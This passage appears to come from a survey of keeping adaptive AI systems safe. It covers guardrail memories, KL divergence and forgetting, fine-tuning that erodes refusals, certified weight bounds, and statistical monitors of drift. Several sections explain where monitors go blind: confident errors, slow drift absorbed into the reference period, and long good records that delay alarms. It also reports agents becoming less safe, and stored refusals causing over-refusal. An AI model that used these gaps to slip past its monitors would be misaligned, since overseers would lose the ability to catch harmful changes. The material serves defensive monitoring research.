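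All these remedies still rely on the model to follow the rule once it has read it. If the mail program itself required a click from the user before deleting anything, the limit would hold whatever the summary left out, because it would be outside the part that changes.

### Notes that make an agent safer

Memory can also store lessons about safety. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives such a memory to a guardrail, a separate model that allows or refuses an agent's proposed actions. The guardrail learns from mistakes that users report, while its weights stay fixed.

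A larger model uses these reports to write general rules, such as that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have had different correct answers, it adds narrower rules. For example, sharing information with a colleague may be fine for routine planning but wrong if the information concerns a client's insurance.

A general rule drawn from a single report may be mistaken, so LiSA waits for more evidence before using it. If a rule has proved right s times and wrong c times, its confidence score is

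$$\text{Conf} = Q_\delta\bigl(\text{Beta}(1 + s,\, 1 + c)\bigr)$$

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the rule might be, given its record. Q_δ is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that reliability, set so that the true value has only a probability δ of falling below it. With δ at 5%, a rule that has never been wrong scores 0.22 after one success and 0.76 after ten. The guardrail uses a general rule only if its score reaches a threshold, which the owner can set higher for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

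Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two collections of privacy decisions and one of harmful agent tasks. They measured performance by F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect guardrail and falls when the guardrail allows something harmful or refuses something legitimate. The table shows the average scores at the end of a simulated period of use, including runs in which some of the reports were wrong.

| Method | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
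|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When a fifth of the reports were wrong, LiSA scored only 0.854 without its confidence check, so the check accounts for most of LiSA's advantage in that condition.

ReasoningBank made agents less safe in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where it stored advice on finishing tasks. Here it stored corrected decisions about what to allow, and the guardrail improved. The harm therefore comes from what the notes contain rather than from keeping notes. LiSA also seems to avoid much of the over-refusal that stored refusals caused, because it learns from wrongly refused actions as well as wrongly allowed ones.

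The simulation favored the guardrail by giving it feedback on its mistakes every day. Real users will notice when it blocks their work, but may never find out that it let private information through. If they report mainly blocked actions, LiSA will collect more evidence for allowing actions than for refusing them, and a confidence score based on those reports cannot correct for leaks nobody noticed.

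Agents can even become more cautious without anyone designing for it. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that sets out their character and principles. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four followed the instructions on fewer pages than they did with the original file. Qwen3-32B went from 16 pages to 10, but two of the other models improved by only one page. About a third of the network's 100 most popular posts discussed safety, which probably explains the improvement, so agents that read a different forum might have learned something else.

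## Whether small changes preserve safety

Owners often accept an update because it changed the system only a little. Whether that is sensible depends on how they measure the change. Comparing weights would miss harm in agents that adapt only by storing memories. One programming agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it received summaries of its own bug fixes, although its weights had not changed.

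### Three kinds of distance

The simplest measure compares the weights before and after an update, for example by adding up the squared changes:

$$\lVert w' - w \rVert^2 = \sum_j (w'_j - w_j)^2$$

Even when a system does retrain, the distance its weights move is an unreliable measure of how much its behavior changes. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by ten and dividing all those leading out of it by ten would change the weights a lot but leave the network's outputs exactly the same. Conversely, a tiny change in the weights can switch a robot's choice from braking to driving on.

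KL divergence compares behaviour instead. For a single state, it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where p(a) is the probability that the released policy takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the adapted policy takes it. The result is zero if the two policies are identical in that state and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually gives a different number.

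Suppose the warehouse robot sees a person ahead and can brake or drive on. For people in yellow vests, adaptation lowers the probability of braking from 99% to 60%. The KL divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.40), or about 0.46. For people in padded suits, the probability falls from 51% to 49%, and the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

If the robot always takes the more probable action, the tiny change is the dangerous one, because the robot still brakes for people in vests but no longer brakes for people in suits. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, as language models usually do with words, the large change is much worse, because the robot now fails to brake for 40% of people in vests, up from 1%.

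For random choices, a small KL divergence limits how much the probability of any outcome can change, to at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence in some encounter is 0.02, the chance of speeding past the person can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee is weak, since keeping the rise below one in 10,000 this way requires a KL divergence below 0.00000002. It is weaker still for language models, because the divergences of the individual tokens add up over an answer. At 0.02 per token, an answer of 100 tokens reaches a total of 2, and the inequality no longer limits the change.

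In practice, people average the KL divergence over many states or requests, so a large change on the few that matter for safety can have little effect on the average. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and fine-tuning cuts a model's refusals of such requests from 99% to 1% and changes nothing else. If we treat refusing and complying as the only two actions, the KL divergence on harmful requests is 4.5, but the average over all requests is only 0.0045.

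### KL divergence and lost skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained many versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions or tool use, and versions of a robot model on picking up a can. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce answers from an outside source, and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The researchers then tested older skills, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

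The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and retrained models, measured on the new task. Measuring it doesn't require a list of everything the model could do before. In the language models, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting.

The relationship was even closer in a small network, where it accounted for 96% of the variation. The network first learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different sets of answers were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these sets was closest to the network's existing behaviour and used it for supervised training. The network then forgot less about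 clothes than it did with reinforcement learning. In this network, at least, how far the behaviour moved mattered more than the type of training.

These were all tests of skills. One of the language benchmarks measured truthfulness, but none measured whether a model still refused harmful requests.

### Learning from one's own outputs

Reinforcement learning usually changed the models less because they learned from answers they were already likely to give. Suppose the digit network sees a 4 and usually answers "4" but sometimes "8". Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, so it changes the network little. A supervised example labelled "0" is just as correct, but it trains the network towards an answer it hardly ever gives.

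*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. The supervised answers came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average number of percentage points the models lost on the tasks they had not trained on. A negative number is an improvement.

| New task | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement |
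|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The models learned less about following instructions from reinforcement learning than from supervised training, but far more about arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning's small losses therefore don't simply come from the models learning less.

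The training answers also have to be recent. When a model wrote its own answers only once, before training, it still forgot a great deal. When it wrote new ones before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing, even with supervised training. By the second pass the model has changed, so its original answers are no longer typical of what it would write.

Each loss figure in Chen and colleagues' table is an average of five tests, two of safety and three of skills, and the published averages do not show the safety results separately. A model that lost six points on each safety test and gained four on each skill test would have an average loss of zero.

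They also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. In Llama 3.2 1B, reinforcement learning on arithmetic produced a KL divergence of 71 and no forgetting. Supervised training on the model's own initial answers about general knowledge produced a smaller divergence, 39, but the model lost 35 points. Divergences this large are presumably totals over whole answers, so answer length may explain part of the mismatch. An owner would still need to know about the mismatch before using a single KL limit for every task.

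Shao and colleagues provide direct evidence that learning from its own outputs does not by itself keep a model safe. The models they trained with Absolute Zero learned from their own attempts at programming problems and gradually became less safe. A model that rarely gives harmful answers while practising programming also gets little practice at refusing.

### The learning rate

Supervised and reinforcement learning differ in more than the source of the answers, so it is hard to say which difference protects old skills. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of the source by using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible next token. Either model can write the text on which the two are compared, so the researchers could change the writer and keep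 everything else the same.

Forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and little on the writer. At the lower of two rates, the students' average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The higher rate also moved many more weights. At that rate, 52% to 60% of the weights moved by less than a millionth, compared with 85% to 90% at the lower rate.

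Forgetting increased here as the weights moved further, although Shenfeld and colleagues had found no consistent link between the two. A higher learning rate could easily cause both, so this result doesn't establish that moving the weights caused the forgetting. It also doesn't contradict the link between forgetting and KL divergence, since larger steps will often change behaviour more too. But it counts against the idea that a model keeps its old skills because it learns from its own text.

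The two results on learning rates are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data. In the distillation experiments, students learned just as well at the lower rate, provided that training used the KL divergence with the teacher's probabilities as p. This is possibly because a teacher's probabilities for every possible token contain far more information than one written answer, so a student can learn enough in small steps. The distillation experiments used only students with at most 1.5 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

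Piskorz and colleagues again measured mostly skills. Their seven tests include one for social bias and one for recognising hateful text, but none for refusing harmful requests.

### KL divergence and lost refusals

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion weights, and a Mistral model to answer harmful requests safely. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, varying the learning rate and length of training, and directly measured the safety of its answers to harmful requests.

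In the Qwen3 models that Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned, safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the model before fine-tuning grew. Larger models kept higher scores. The comparison accounts for KL divergence, so it is less likely that larger models scored higher only because training changed them less.

Most ordinary fine-tuning produced a KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Beyond about 0.3, the models' helpfulness collapsed too, so an owner would probably notice the damage. Below that level, a model could become less safe while remaining useful.

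Sabbaghi and colleagues also showed that the same KL divergence can cost one model much more safety than another. They gave some models a different kind of safety training, called FRPO, before the fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r. FRPO instead maximises

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

together with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. 𝔼 is the average over the model's possible answers to a request, and a small λ makes bad answers count for more. Suppose one model always earns a safety reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 in 90% of its answers and 0 in the rest. Their averages are equal. With λ at 0.2, however, the first model scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45.

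The formula is derived from the lowest average reward that later training could cause by moving the model a limited KL divergence. If a model already gives some very bad answers, a small shift in probability can make it give many more of them.

During later fine-tuning, models trained with FRPO kept higher safety scores than models with ordinary safety training at the same KL divergence, except at the very beginning, when the ordinary models scored slightly higher. The FRPO models did not learn less from the fine-tuning; after maths training, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on the maths test and the ordinary version 55.5%. A method that looks for weights that still work well after small changes in any direction preserved safety less well than FRPO. Many weight changes hardly affect behaviour, so protecting against all of them wastes effort.

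An owner therefore can't look up a safe KL divergence that applies to every model. As Sabbaghi and colleagues point out, the limit in FRPO is also an average over requests, so it permits large changes on a few of them.

### A box of safe weights

Anisimov and colleagues' four-step method, SafeAdapt, starts from the states where a wrong action does harm and calculates how far each weight can move before a harmful action becomes possible in any of them.

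1. Engineers write a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to harm. In Frozen Lake, moving towards a neighbouring hole is unsafe. A program applies the rule everywhere and lists the safe actions in every safety-critical state, meaning every state with at least one unsafe action.
2. The program checks that the released policy gives the safe actions enough probability in each of these states. If it doesn't, the method stops, because no safe region can surround an unsafe policy.
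3. The program computes a box around the released weights. It gives each weight w_j its own permitted change α_j, so that every policy whose weights all stay between w_j − α_j and w_j + α_j passes the same check. It makes the box as large as it can.
4. The policy then trains on the new task in the usual way. After each update, the program clips any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. If a weight starts at 0.50 and may change by 0.03, an update to 0.56 becomes 0.53.

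How much probability is enough depends on the number of safe actions. The method assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, so in each critical state some safe action must be more probable than every unsafe one. If M actions are safe, this is certain when their total probability is above

$$\frac{M}{1+M}$$

If three of four actions are safe, the threshold is 3/4. When the safe actions have a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4. The unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. A lower threshold would not guarantee this. If the safe actions had a total of 74%, each could have just under 25%, and the unsafe action would be the most probable at 26%.

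The same argument works for any M. At least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1+M), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. But the check is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives the safe actions 50%, 10% and 10% and the unsafe one 30% would choose a safe action, but it fails the check because the safe actions total only 70%.

A box contains infinitely many policies, so SafeAdapt calculates with ranges instead of testing each policy. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the signal lies between 1.8 and 2.2. SafeAdapt carries such ranges through every layer to find the lowest total probability that the safe actions could have anywhere in the box.

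The ranges are conservative. If a later layer subtracts this signal from itself, the true result is always zero, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. The excess tends to grow from layer to layer, so the certified box for a deep network may be much smaller than the actual safe region.

This still limits how far the weights can move, but a calculation relates that limit to the actions that matter for safety. EWC doesn't relate weight changes to actions in this way, and a strong enough reward can outweigh its penalty for changing them.

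### Losses that trials miss

Anisimov and colleagues retrained controllers on a second layout of each game, with ten repetitions per method. The first two numeric columns show how safe the controllers remained on the old layout, and the third shows how often they completed the new one.

| Game and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe runs, old layout | Success, new layout |
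|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, plain fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Frozen Lake, an ordinary trial would have revealed the loss at once. The spread of the results implies that the 10% represents one controller out of ten that still made the trip safely. EWC kept 94% of the critical states safe, but four of its ten controllers failed.

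The loss in Poisoned Apple is harder to find, because the agents' routes never led through the 7% of critical states where they would have chosen badly. Repeating the trial would not have revealed it, because an agent that always takes its most probable action from the same starting point follows the same route every time. 300 successful trials would therefore provide no more evidence than one. A run of 300 trials without a failure is usually taken to mean that the failure rate is below about 1%, but this requires trials that vary in the ways real use does.

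Such a loss of safety can appear long after the update that caused it. A new starting point or a later update may lead the agent through a state where the earlier update had made its choice of action unsafe. An investigator who examined only the latest update could then blame the wrong one.

In a small game, the tester can put the agent into every critical state and record its choice, which is how Anisimov and colleagues found the 7%. The owner of a warehouse robot cannot list every state but can start trials away from the robot's usual routes, with people in unusual places. A language model needs to be tested on kinds of requests its users rarely send. For the model Gulati and Raval fine-tuned with a small LoRA rank, that meant testing with images as well as text.

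Tests on larger grids confirmed that one measure of safety can rise while the other falls. On Frozen Lake grids with sides of four, six and eight squares, EWC kept 67%, 74% and 79% of the critical states safe. The share of safe runs was 30% on the smallest grid but only 10% and 12% on the larger ones, where a longer route passes through more places where one bad choice can end the run.

### What the certificate covers

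SafeAdapt guarantees retention, meaning that on the old task the adapted policy will choose a safe action in every critical state, wherever it starts. This also holds for every version of the policy during training, but only if it takes its most probable action. A policy that explores at random could still step into a hole on the old layout.

The certificate does not cover the new task. The engineers labelled the holes in the old layout, so an agent may fall into the new ones both while it learns and afterwards.

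Passing the safety check also doesn't guarantee that the agent can do the old task or the new one, since an agent that never moves could pass. The box may contain no policy that reaches the new goal, or none that still reaches the old one. On the largest Frozen Lake grid, SafeAdapt succeeded on the new layout 88% of the time, while plain fine-tuning always succeeded. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain fine-tuning.

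The labels also need care because they account for only the next step. That is enough in Frozen Lake, where an agent beside a hole can always turn away. But a robot moving too fast to brake in time has no safe action left, and the method requires at least one in every critical state. Engineers would have to label the earlier acceleration as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving such labels from a shield, which already accounts for these later effects.

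The largest obstacle is the number of states, because the method has to list every critical one. This is easy on a grid of 64 squares, but even a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous worlds to future work. In addition, nobody can write a rule that labels every harmful answer from a language model, so the owner still has to test the refusals of each new version.

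## Statistical alarms for a system that keeps changing

If a robot retrains once a night, its owner can test each new version, but some systems change too fast for that. Yandex Music's recommender receives new weights every 10 minutes, and a classifier that adapts to every batch of 32 images has a new version after each one. Even if a version labelled all 32 images correctly, its owner could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was below about 9%, and by then the version would no longer be in use.

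The owner can instead combine the results of many versions. Schirmer and colleagues average the error rates of all the versions so far, each measured on the data it actually handled:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

R_k(p_k) is the error rate of the version in use at step k. The average of these error rates across steps, called the running risk, describes the adaptation process as a whole, and an alarm can sound when it rises too far.

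### Why repeated checks need a different interval

The owner sees only a sample of errors, so the true error rate is uncertain. An ordinary 95% confidence interval accounts for this uncertainty, but only if the owner fixes the number of cases in advance and checks the result once. An owner who recalculates the interval after every case and acts on the first bad result has many chances to raise a false alarm.

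Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common way to monitor language model products, which repeats a standard statistical test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, define it as a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each case, such that

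$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where θ is the true value and α is the permitted chance of error. An ordinary interval meets this condition for each n separately. In a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that even one interval misses the true value is at most 5%, however long the series runs. The owner can therefore look at any moment, stop early or carry on longer than planned.

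One way to build such a sequence is to divide α among the checks, as Wachi and colleagues' PLS does among its rounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that this makes the intervals wider than necessary because it doesn't account for the data that successive checks share.

Newer methods are based on betting. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the error rate is above a limit r. After t cases the gambler has

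$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - r)\bigr)$$

where z_i is 1 if case i was an error and 0 if not, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier cases.

Suppose r is 10% and λ is always 2. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. The chance of ever reaching ten units is then at most 10%, even in an endless game, so an owner who sounds the alarm at ten units has at most that chance of ever raising a false one. If the true rate is 30%, the gambler typically reaches ten units within about 20 cases.

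### Building the alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for models that stay fixed, and Schirmer and colleagues extended it to models that adapt. It takes four steps.

1. Before release, the developers measure the error rate on n labelled cases, called calibration cases. They add a margin to get an upper bound U on the true rate:

$$U = \hat{R}_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

2. The owner chooses a tolerance ε, the largest rise in the error rate that is acceptable.
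3. In operation, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound L_t on the running risk after each step.
4. The alarm sounds when L_t > U + ε.

The formula in step 1 is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error measure between 0 and 1. With 1,000 calibration cases and an α of 2.5%, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. If the classifier erred on 10% of the calibration cases and the tolerance is 5 points, the threshold is 10 + 4.3 + 5, or about 19%, so the error rate could almost double without an alarm. With 10,000 calibration cases, the threshold would fall to 16.4%.

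The observed error rate must exceed the threshold by some margin before the alarm sounds, because L_t lies below the observed rate. This margin shrinks as cases accumulate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error allowances for U and L_t, which Schirmer and colleagues set at 2.5% and 17.5%, for a total of 20%.

The guarantee holds even if the data and the classifier keep changing, provided the confidence sequence remains valid for the average of changing error rates. Schirmer and colleagues use a sequence of this type instead of the simple betting version, which assumes a constant error rate.

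The alarm also does not sound for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then blurred, shifted or drew zigzags over them. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points, although they were probably the easiest for a person to read. An alarm that reacted to any change in the images would have sounded for all three.

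### How a good record hides a late change

Suppose the warehouse robot breaks its speed limit in 1% of encounters for the first 10,000 encounters, and an update then raises the rate to 5%. After n more encounters, the running average is

$$\frac{100 + 0.05n}{10{,}000 + n}$$

The running average passes 2% only after more than 3,333 further encounters. By then the robot has broken the limit about 167 more times, compared with 33 at the old rate. If the same change had come after 1,000 encounters, the average would have passed 2% after 333 more. A longer record of good behavior therefore delays the point at which the running average shows the change.

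This is a particular problem for an adapting system because the good record belongs to versions that no longer exist. The alarm tests whether the average over all versions is acceptable, but the safety of a person in the robot's path depends only on the current version.

A simple remedy is to average only recent cases. With a window of 500 encounters, the average would pass 2% after about 125 encounters at the new rate. But smaller samples vary more. Even if the true rate stays at 1%, about 1.3% of these windows will contain more than ten violations by chance, enough to trigger a false alarm. Over 10,000 encounters, or 20 separate windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost a quarter, and higher if the owner checks after every encounter. Timans and colleagues also found that sliding windows shorten the delay but make false alarms more likely.

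Change-point tests are used to detect when the error rate changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to turn their alarm into such a test by starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm as soon as any of them detects an excessive error rate. A test started just after the harmful update includes no data from before it, so earlier good performance doesn't delay detection.

Shekhar and Ramdas start a new confidence sequence with every case and declare a change when no single value lies in all the intervals. For instance, the violation rate may be between 0.5% and 1.5% according to the first sequence, but between 3% and 8% according to one that started last week. This test would also declare a change if the system improved, so an owner who expects the system to learn may prefer to test only for excessive errors.

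Change-point tests offer weaker protection against false alarms. Shekhar and Ramdas guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α cases. If a robot has 1,000 encounters a day and its owner will accept one false alarm a year, α must be about one in 365,000. Such a small α delays detection only moderately. The size of the change matters far more, since a rise half as large can take roughly four times as long to detect.

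Shekhar and Ramdas's method can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, by making each new sequence stricter than the last. But the detection delay then grows without limit as the time before the change increases. The owner of a system that runs for years must therefore accept either occasional false alarms or increasingly slow detection. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms where late detection would be more harmful.

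### Monitoring without labels

All these alarms need to know which cases were errors. In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts itself to incoming images that nobody has labelled, so its errors are unknown. Schirmer and colleagues use the classifier's own uncertainty as a substitute:

$$u = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. If its favourite answer has a probability of 70%, the uncertainty is 0.3. The monitor counts an answer as uncertain if u is above a threshold λ.

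Uncertain answers are not always wrong, so the monitor allows for some that are right. It estimates the running error rate as at least

$$(\text{share uncertain on site}) - (\text{share uncertain but correct before release})$$

Suppose 8% of answers were uncertain but correct before release, and 35% are uncertain on site. The monitor's lower bound on the share of wrong answers on site is then 27%, minus a margin for the limited sample.

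This conclusion assumes that, on average, the share of on-site answers that are uncertain but correct does not exceed the sum of two other shares: uncertain but correct answers before release, and confident but wrong answers on site. If fog makes a classifier less confident but its answers are still correct, the assumption can fail, and the alarm may sound without cause. Checking the assumption requires labels, which the owner lacks.

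Confident mistakes, by contrast, make the assumption easier to meet, so the protection against false alarms remains, but they don't count towards the estimated error rate. A classifier that makes many mistakes, all with complete confidence, could therefore satisfy the assumption and never trigger the alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods on three collections of images:

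- ImageNet-C contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with artificial damage, in this case random noise.
- Yearbook contains portraits of American high school students. The classifier learned to tell male from female students in pictures from 1930 to 1969, and then had to do so in pictures from 1970 to 2013.
- FMoW-Time contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use. Training covered 2002 to 2014, and the tests covered 2015 to 2017.

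With the strongest noise, the alarm sounded for all four methods in fewer than 25 steps of 32 images each, or fewer than 800 images. It also sounded for Yearbook, where the error rate had risen above the tolerance. It correctly stayed silent for undamaged photographs and for the satellite images, where errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. The assumption held in nearly all cases after an initial period.

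A few true labels can replace the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most cases and a small number of true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases, but 10% on a labelled sample where the true rate is 13%. The correction adds the missing 3 percentage points, for an estimate of 15%.

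Zhang and colleagues monitored a question-answering language model using one true label for every 15 unlabelled cases. From step 200, they added questions the model could not answer. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm did not sound until around step 500, about 220 steps later. When they used only the true labels, it sounded at step 530.

In another test, the noise in images gradually increased. Zhang and colleagues' alarm sounded about 160 steps after the error rate had passed the limit, and Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never sounded. However, the classifier did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues had already reported that their way of choosing thresholds works better for adapting models than for fixed ones.

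### When adaptation makes a model too confident

A monitor that relies on uncertainty is in difficulty if the system learns to be more certain. Many methods of test-time adaptation train for exactly this. They reduce the entropy of the classifier's predictions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 100%, and highest when all classes are equally likely. A well-trained classifier is usually right when it is certain, so making it more certain on unfamiliar images can improve its answers. TENT, a widely used method, lowers entropy by adjusting only the normalisation layers. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) calls this the dominant approach.

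But entropy does not depend on whether an answer is correct. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways a model can reduce entropy without learning anything useful. The model can enlarge all its internal scores, which makes every answer look more certain, or shift all its answers towards one class.

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how adaptation affects calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When TENT adapted a classifier to noisy images, the calibration error tripled. It rose steadily even though the kind of noise never changed, so the adaptation itself caused the growing overconfidence.

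Schirmer and colleagues' monitor can work without perfect calibration as long as wrong answers are usually less certain than right ones, but the threshold between them has to move as the classifier changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and before release wrong answers had an uncertainty of about 0.6 and right ones about 0.1. If adaptation reduces these figures to 0.2 and 0.02, the monitor will count the wrong answers as certain, although a threshold of 0.1 would still separate the two.

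The monitor therefore keeps the labelled calibration cases and runs each new version on them. It then chooses the threshold that best separates that version's right answers from its wrong ones. This takes computing time, though reducing the calibration cases from 1,000 to 100 delayed detection only slightly, if at all. But the calibration cases come from the original conditions, so a threshold that works for clear photographs may not work for the noisy ones the classifier now receives.

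Some adaptation methods make uncertainty useless as an alarm signal at any threshold. With two methods that adapt only the classifier's last layer, uncertainty varied so little between images that the alarm failed under strong noise. Schirmer and colleagues got better results by measuring the distance between the model's internal representation of an image and the nearest typical example of a class. An owner who changes the adaptation method may therefore also need a new monitor.

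### Collapse to a single answer

In the worst case, reducing entropy leads a classifier to give every image the same label. If it labels every image a dog with complete certainty, its entropy is zero, the best possible score.

*CAMA* (2026) proves how this happens when the same class is the most probable one for every image in a batch. The average probability of that class is at least e^(−H), where H is the average entropy. When H falls to 0.1, this probability is at least 90%, and at 0.01 it is at least 99%. Each small step that lowers a prediction's entropy also widens the lead of its most probable class, so further training of the same kind makes the error worse.

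Accuracy may improve before it declines. *COME* (2024) reports that accuracy under TENT rose briefly, then fell quickly until the model collapsed. An owner who tested the classifier only in the first few minutes would have concluded that adaptation was working.

Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made a classifier collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy images. After a few steps, the classifier assigned every image to the same class. They had set the tolerance at 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The alarm sounded shortly after the collapse.

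The recalibration probably explains how a monitor based on uncertainty could detect a classifier that had become so certain. A classifier that assigns every image to the same one of 1,000 classes is wrong about nearly all the calibration images too, so the best threshold counts almost every answer as suspect. With the original threshold, the monitor might have missed the failure.

Very low entropy can also serve as a warning. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) keeps a moving average of the entropy and restores the original settings if the average falls below a small threshold. This catches extreme collapse, but a moderately overconfident classifier's average may stay above the threshold.

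### Drift in agents and robots

A language agent can drift for more reasons than a classifier can. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy. An owner could monitor all of these by comparing the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, but an agent that learns is supposed to behave differently over time.

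In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this difficulty with five simulated agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, raised an alarm whenever a measure of the group's behaviour moved too far from its average over a reference period.

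With a fixed reference period, the chart repeatedly raised alarms when the agents were only learning new answers. Most of these alarms disappeared when the reference period was continually updated to cover the last 200 steps. The researchers then made one agent give a meaningless phrase in up to 75% of its answers. The chart clearly detected this change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the reference period shifted along with it and the chart mostly missed it, while the other agents became less accurate and did not recover.

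Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this choice between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm may partly avoid the choice, because it checks errors against a fixed limit instead of comparing current behaviour with past behaviour. An agent that learns a new correct answer does not add to its errors, but counting errors requires someone to know which answers are correct.

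The timing of the reference period also matters. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe early on and stayed that way, so an owner who waited for such an agent to settle before starting the reference period would have recorded the less safe behaviour as normal.

People can't label every answer an agent gives, so companies often have another language model judge the answers. The judge may change too, for instance when its provider updates it. Li distinguishes changes in the agent from changes in the judge by using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores this set. The agent cannot affect these old answers, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ones, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never reported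 it as a change in the agent.

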